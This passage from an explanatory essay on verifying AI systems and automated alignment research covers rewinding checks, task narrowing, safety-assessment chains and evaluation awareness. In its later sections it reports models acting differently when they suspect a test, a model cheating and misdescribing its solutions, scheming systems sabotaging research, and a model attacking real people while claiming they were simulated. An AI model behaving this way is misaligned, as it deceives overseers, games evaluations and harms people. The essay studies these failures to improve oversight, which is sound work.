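Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make such checks cheaper by using the fact that people can save an AI system's state and restore it later. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. The AI system settles on an answer to every small question, and the checker saves its state.
2. The system proves that its overall conclusion follows from those answers.
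3. The checker asks for a few answers chosen at random, restoring the saved state before each request.
4. The checker answers the same questions independently, and rejects the conclusion if any answer differs.

Restoring the system is like interviewing witnesses in separate rooms. The system has no memory of the checker's other questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to match each other.

In the researchers' experiment, each small question was whether a simple image classifier would recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The overall answer was a majority vote over as many as 67 million of these questions. The checker needed to check only about 76 of them, chosen at random, to have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. Roughly 30 per cent of the answers would have to be false to change the result, so the sample would almost certainly include a false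 one.

Guan and colleagues note that a checker could have estimated this majority by asking a random sample of questions, without help from the AI system. The full method is useful for tasks that combine the small answers in more complicated ways. The experiment shows that the procedure runs, but not that important tasks are robust. A contract with one ruinous clause is not robust, and a random sample would probably miss the clause. The procedure also fails if the AI system can leave notes for itself somewhere the checker does not restore.

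Each method therefore needs a different kind of judge. A critic needs a judge who can confirm a fault and makes the effort to do so. Debate needs a judge who finds true arguments more convincing than false ones, even when the false ones are better written. A rewindable proof needs a judge who can answer the sampled questions correctly and controls the AI system's memory.

### Redesigning a hospital's energy plan

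Suppose a hospital asks a consultant, who may be a person or an AI system, to "propose a plan to cut the hospital's energy use". A bad plan could easily escape notice. If it promises savings of 15 per cent and energy use falls after a mild winter, nobody will know whether the plan worked. The hospital can redesign the task as follows:

1. **Requirements:** The consultant's target is to use less energy on each ward while keeping rooms between 20 and 24°C. The hospital holds back a validation goal, which is that energy use must not rise elsewhere in the building.
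2. **Recorded predictions:** The consultant predicts that daily energy use on one ward will fall from 1,000 to 850 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Slower ventilation fans at night will save 70 kWh, new lighting 30 and changes to equipment 50.
3. **Pilot ward:** The hospital tries the plan on one ward for eight weeks and leaves a similar ward unchanged.
4. **Hidden meters:** The hospital measures energy use in nearby corridors and storerooms without telling the consultant.
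5. **Stopping rule:** The trial ends if any room is outside the temperature range for more than an hour, or if the nurse in charge asks to stop.

After eight weeks, the pilot ward is using 850 kWh a day, as the consultant predicted. But the unchanged ward has fallen from 1,000 to 960 because the weather is warmer, so the plan can account for only 110 kWh of the saving. The hidden meters show that corridor use has risen by 50 kWh, because the "changes to equipment" consisted of charging it outside the ward. The real saving is 60 kWh, or about 6 per cent.

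The consultant drops the equipment change and predicts a saving of 60 kWh compared with the unchanged ward. A second pilot confirms this, and the hidden meters show no increase elsewhere. The hospital adopts the plan on every ward.

Suppose the slower fans raise the share of patients who catch an infection in the hospital from 2 to 2.5 per cent. If 200 patients pass through the pilot ward in eight weeks, the hospital should expect about five infections instead of four, a difference nobody would notice. But if the hospital treats 20,000 patients a year, the plan will cause about 100 extra infections annually. The meters record only energy, and the stopping rule covers only temperature and the nurse's concerns.

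Counting infections during the pilot would not have solved this, because reliably detecting the difference would take about 14,000 patients in each group. Requiring a minimum rate of airflow would work better, since an engineer can measure it in an afternoon. The recorded predictions make this fix easier to find, because they show that much of the saving comes from the fans. An infection-control specialist who read them might object before the trial began. But the hospital would have to think of asking one, and the specialist would have to know how much airflow is enough.

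### What narrowing the task costs

The redesigned task also excludes some good plans. A new boiler or better insulation might save far more energy than slower fans, but the hospital cannot test either on one ward for eight weeks. A consultant who wants to pass will propose changes that a short pilot can measure.

Whether narrowing a request is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad plan can do. Suppose an open-ended request has a 40 per cent chance of producing a plan that gains the hospital $1 million and a 60 per cent chance of one that loses $1 million, for an average loss of $200,000. A narrower request has a 95 per cent chance of gaining $300,000 and a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 million, for an average gain of $235,000. But if a bad plan would lose only $100,000, the open-ended request is better, with an average gain of $340,000 compared with $280,000.

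Extra requirements can exclude good plans too. A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* argued that people call an unexpected solution clever when they like the result and an exploited loophole when they do not, so a system that blocks one will block the other. The post's author replied that the two differ in whether the plan gives people what they want, and that the validation goals should therefore contain only things people want. This is hard to do, since even the post's own list for the coffee example includes using the kettle in the kitchen, which would rule out good coffee from a neighbour's machine.

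Anthropic narrowed the tasks in its studies in similar ways. It chose weak-to-strong supervision because that problem has a single objective measure of success, and it acknowledges that most alignment problems are less tidy. In the August study, each method was trained for about 30 minutes on one processor, which let the agents try hundreds of ideas. Such short runs would not work for failures that appear only after an AI system has been working for days. The agents also could not work on a failure that had no benchmark yet.

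A designer can limit this drawback by narrowing only part of a task. The hospital could use the pilot to test the fans and lighting and ask an independent engineer to assess the boiler. Its evidence for the boiler would be weaker, but it would know which of the promised savings it had measured and which depended on the engineer's judgement.

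## Can AI safety research be checked in these ways?

Anthropic's automated researchers worked on safety problems that already had a score, and much other safety research can be scored too. If someone proposes a monitor that detects backdoors, other researchers can plant some and count how many it finds. But people most need to check whether an AI system much more capable than today's will still behave well when it could seize power or do other irreversible harm.

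Nobody can safely test such a system by putting it in that position. A drug company can try a drug on a few patients first, and Christiano's low-stakes argument works because no small set of decisions matters much. With such a system, the first failure could leave people unable to respond, so a bad safety proposal might never be shown to be bad. People have to judge the proposal from its content, from what they know about the system, or from trials on weaker systems and in artificial situations.

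### Soares's three grounds for confidence

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines someone about to launch an AGI, an AI system with general abilities at or above the human level. The system will perform a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Soares asks what could justify even 50 per cent confidence that this will go well, and sorts the possible answers into three kinds:

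- *Output evaluation*: people have reviewed the system's plan and are confident that it will work, whatever the system's motives.
- *Cognitive interpretability*: people understand the system's thinking well enough to know that it is only looking for good outcomes, even if they can't predict what it will do.
- *Heavy precedent*: the system has done many similar tasks before, and its developers have fixed the problems that came up.

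Output evaluation is a form of output-focused verification, while interpretability and precedent are process-focused. Soares expects all three to fail.

His example of output evaluation is a plan written as an enormous string of bits that will control the system's machinery. People decode it and find instructions for making long strands of DNA. These supposedly code for a protein factory, which people can use to build a nanofactory, a machine that assembles other machines from molecules. A biologist could read every letter of the DNA and still be unable to confirm that it does only this.

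A realistic plan would be even harder to check, because much of it would not exist yet. The system might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments and use the results to design the protein factory. Soares compares such a plan to a tree rather than a story. If it includes 20 experiments, each with two possible results that call for different next steps, it can unfold in more than a million ways. Someone who approves the plan is trusting the system to choose well at each branch, which requires knowing how the system thinks.

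Soares doubts that people will have this knowledge, because developers train AI systems instead of designing their thinking, but he is less sure of this than of his other two conclusions. As for precedent, he knows of no pivotal act that people could rehearse safely. A system clever enough to design nanotechnology could probably tell a rehearsal from the real act.

### Yudkowsky's claim and Christiano's reply

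MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, available on MIRI's website. He claims that people cannot check any AGI output powerful enough for a pivotal act. To be useful, the system has to produce a plan that people could not have made, so it must know something about the world that they don't. Without that knowledge, they cannot work out what the plan will do. If they could work out all the plan's effects, the system would have to be much weaker than people in that field.

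He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

But people can sometimes learn enough to check a plan. A visitor could show the thirteenth-century builder that gas heats up when squeezed and cools when it expands, and the builder could test this with a pump. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, and Lean checked the proofs. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans with many possible side effects in a field such as biology, where an AI system could explain how the plan works and leave out the fact that makes it dangerous.

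He also argues that trials on weaker systems will miss many of the problems. Deliberate deception of the developers, for example, may appear only in very capable systems, and trials are no longer trustworthy once it does. If we guess that deception is about average in how early it appears, around half of the problems will first appear after it. He acknowledges that this is a guess from ignorance, so the figure of one half is very uncertain. He adds that the field of AI safety has no way to recognise real progress, so an extra billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise.

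Christiano replied the same year. He agreed that people can't learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, but argued that they can learn a great deal from experiments and smaller failures beforehand. He also rejected the assumption that an AI system has to save the world in one decisive act. Less powerful systems could reduce the risk gradually, for example by contributing to alignment research. He expected that people could evaluate those contributions because checking research is usually much easier than producing it.

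If Christiano is right, people have to judge a long series of research papers, each of which an expert can evaluate, instead of having to approve the nanofactory. But there may not be time for this if another company is about to build a dangerous system.

### Starting with the research that is easiest to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes a position close to Christiano's. He focuses on building AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Anyone who could build a safe superintelligence should also be able to build these systems. If built, they can do much of the remaining work far faster than people could.

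Whether people can evaluate that work depends on its type. Carlsmith distinguishes three:

- *Number-go-up* research aims to improve a clear measurement, such as a model's score on a benchmark.
- *Normal science* produces experiments, hypotheses and predictions that researchers know how to judge. He includes mathematics, because its methods of checking are strong.
- *Conceptual research* deals with questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle, so people mainly have to think about them. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical examples.

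Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of judging such work. They have been much worse at judging philosophy. He therefore suggests starting with empirical alignment research and using the automated researchers to test and improve the methods for evaluating everything else. These researchers could run thousands of experiments on how well AI critics help people find errors, or on whether a model that is honest on easy questions stays honest on hard ones.

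Companies that want to automate physics or medicine face many of the same evaluation problems, so they have a commercial reason to solve them. Carlsmith finds this only partly comforting. Research on making AI more capable has more clear measurements than alignment research, so AI may speed it up first. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback.

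His plan becomes harder if the AI systems are *scheming*, which means secretly working towards goals of their own. Such systems could sabotage research that people can't check well, or withhold good ideas. People would have to check each piece of work much more rigorously, because they couldn't assume that its errors were honest mistakes.

### Turning research into a safety assessment

Even without scheming, good experiments do not by themselves show that a system is safe, because someone has to decide what they imply about it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, consider a plan in which AI agents help people produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next, more capable agent. This is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the assessment is good enough, developers release that agent and use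 it to help assess its successor.

Small risks add up in such a chain. If each assessment has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing an agent, the chance of no such error in ten generations is only about 60 per cent.

Some AI safety research consists of *crisp tasks*, which have clear success criteria that experts agree on, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Other parts are *fuzzy tasks*, which lack such criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An important example is deciding what an honesty test on one model implies about the behaviour of a stronger one.

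Crisp tasks often contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. A programmer who confirms that the code runs can still miss a poor choice by the agent.

Human researchers make mistakes too, but the AISI paper gives five reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to find:

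1. **Optimisation pressure:** Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that people overlook.
2. **Unfamiliar mistakes:** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for. Few human researchers would do this, so reviewers may not look for it.
3. **Correlated research:** Copies of the same model share their training and are likely to make the same mistakes.
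4. **Volume:** Agents can produce so much evidence that reviewers have to hurry and can't keep track of how the pieces depend on each other.
5. **Arguments beyond human understanding:** A method for controlling superintelligence might rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

Scientists have made many bad judgements and later corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and eventually abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this kind of correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This argument is stronger for later agents than for early ones, because if developers wrongly clear an agent too weak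 to do irreversible harm, they may still discover the mistake and learn from it.

### Five findings that share one assumption

An assessment can also be badly wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Five studies then each produce a result that is four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe become 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9 per cent.

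Suppose all five studies rely on the same assumption about how to interpret the model's internal activity. In the extreme case, the other four only repeat what the first one found. The odds that the model is safe are then still 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. The chance that it is unsafe is 20 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, about 200 times as high.

The studies don't have to be exact copies for this to happen. Suppose a safe model passes each of five tests with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests share a flaw that makes every model pass. The probability of five passes is then 0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1 = 0.395 for a safe model and 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 = 0.100 for an unsafe one, so the odds are again about 4 to 1.

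If the model passes ten tests of the same kind instead of five, the probability that it is safe falls from 80 to about 66 per cent. A safe model should fail about two tests in ten, so a perfect record suggests that the tests are flawed. Adding a single new study to the first five would raise the probability to 94 per cent, if the study also favoured safety by 4 to 1 and did not share the flaw.

In practice, nobody knows all the assumptions that the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some dependencies appear only when three or more papers are considered together. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

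Asking an agent to select the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead run a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A separate agent would test whether they do by trying to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People would have less to read, but a false assumption behind all the original research could easily carry over into the new studies.

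### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he is more optimistic than ever, but reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025.

Leike's optimism comes mainly from how well current models respond to alignment training. In early 2025 some models often cheated on tests or lied, and he was getting nervous. Anthropic measures such problems with automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into bad behaviour and another scores what happens. Between May and November 2025, the scores of successive Claude models improved a lot. Leike calls these audits very imperfect, but says other tests and users' impressions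 are consistent with them.

He also thinks people have set themselves too difficult a goal in trying to align a superintelligence directly. They only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust, and it can work on the harder problem. Since this model will work at a human level in a field its developers know well, they should be able to read and understand what it does.

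Leike also thinks people can work around the lack of progress on fuzzy tasks. Several areas of alignment research already have a score, such as the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong supervision. Elsewhere, researchers could write detailed marking criteria and revise them until they are hard to exploit. If models are bad at choosing promising ideas, they can try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

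One reader objected that the performance gap recovered is easy to calculate but does not reflect the hard problem that researchers want to study. Anthropic tried one of its agents' top methods on a larger model and got a poor result, which is consistent with the objection, though that was a single trial.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised a broader objection in the comments. Human science corrects its mistakes because separate groups make different ones and criticise each other, but a field run by copies of one model would lose much of that variety. People also can't isolate the fuzzy judgements and check only those, because every long piece of research is full of them.

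Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expects people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, which would let them notice a repeated mistake and instruct the models to avoid it. He also thinks most small judgements don't matter much. Both replies depend on people being able to tell which results and judgements are important. Repeating experiments doesn't answer Pfau's objection either, since it exposes lucky results but not a misinterpretation shared by every copy of the model.

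### Teaching models to judge what people cannot

If people can't reliably judge a task, they might train a model on easier questions and hope it also judges the harder ones truthfully. They might also look for signs of truth inside the model without using any correct answers, which researchers call *unsupervised elicitation*. The Anthropic study *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested both approaches under more realistic conditions than earlier work.

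One of the methods pairs each statement with its denial, then searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that gives the two confident and opposite values. Truth should produce such a pattern, because a statement and its denial can't both be true. But other properties can produce one too. Agreeing with a left-wing claim and disagreeing with it are also opposites, so the method may find political leaning instead.

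This is one of three challenges in the study. When the researchers used statements about politics, most methods picked up political leaning even though the instructions were about truth. The second challenge is that dangerous cases are rare in real life. To test this, they trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 50, 99 or 100 per cent were safe, and then had them rank sequences as safe or malicious. The unsupervised methods did badly even on the balanced data, and often got worse when malicious examples were rare or absent.

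The third challenge was to recognise questions without a clear answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions, on which a method should be uncertain. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, and one classified all the liberal opinions as correct.

Combining several detectors sometimes helped, as did combining easy questions with unsupervised training, but no technique did well on all three challenges. The study used fairly small models and left out several approaches, including weak-to-strong supervision, so it does not show that the problem is unsolvable. The most worrying implication is that a method could fail in real use without anyone finding out until it caused serious harm. The researchers could see when a method went wrong because they knew the right answers, but people would turn to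 these methods in practice because they lacked them.

### Checking whether the researchers understand the work

Leike's argument assumes that people will read and understand what automated researchers do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of work could prevent this long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, which the person could do without understanding it.

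The proposed remedy resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without help from AI. No one person has to know everything, but somebody on the team has to understand each important part.

The auditors expect a team to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the team did the work, and to be familiar with the findings and analysis. They do not expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry already knows. A team that fails must pause the work, and any release that depends on it, until it passes. Repeated failures can lead the company to suspend the responsible unit's releases and withdraw earlier ones.

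Audits of this kind would give people a reason to read what they approve. They would also catch some problems caused by the volume of AI research, since a team that has stopped reading its agents' code will struggle to explain it. But a team can understand an experiment and still be wrong about what it implies for a stronger model. The exception for model behaviour is reasonable, because nobody could pass an audit without it, but it means researchers don't have to explain what matters most for safety.

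The audits would also rule out some good research. Bowkis and colleagues think it possible that the best method for controlling a superintelligence relies on an argument that no person can follow. If it does, the method's developers could not pass an audit, and a company would have to give up the method or accept it without understanding why it works.

### Models that suspect a test

Trials on current models are the main alternative to trusting an argument, but they provide little evidence about a model that behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it or act differently because of it.

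Suppose that an unsafe model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, and misbehaves in 80 per cent of other cases. If it detects such signs in 96 per cent of tests, it will pass any one test with a probability of 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.2, or about 97 per cent. A single pass is therefore almost no evidence of safety. The chance that it passes 100 independent tests is only about 4 per cent, so a large number of tests might still expose it. But this works only if the tests in which it detects no signs give it a real incentive to misbehave, and those tests may offer the least.

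Other evidence suggests that awareness of tests does affect what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. The auditing system found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

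*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

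This was a few days' work on one unusual task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, a tester who used only tasks that were obviously tests would see about a fifth of the true rate of cheating. Fable 5.2 had also appeared almost completely honest on most of peralice's other tasks. At first, peralice thought the automatic grader was wrong about the few attempts it had marked as cheating, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions.

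Leike reported in January 2026 that awareness of tests had played a fairly small part in the improvement of Anthropic's models. When the company removed training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved. That is good evidence about Opus 4.5, but Fable 5.2's behaviour suggests that developers have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

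A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. AISI had its own incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. AISI's study *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

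Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model writes that it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because an unsafe model with the goal of passing would behave well too.
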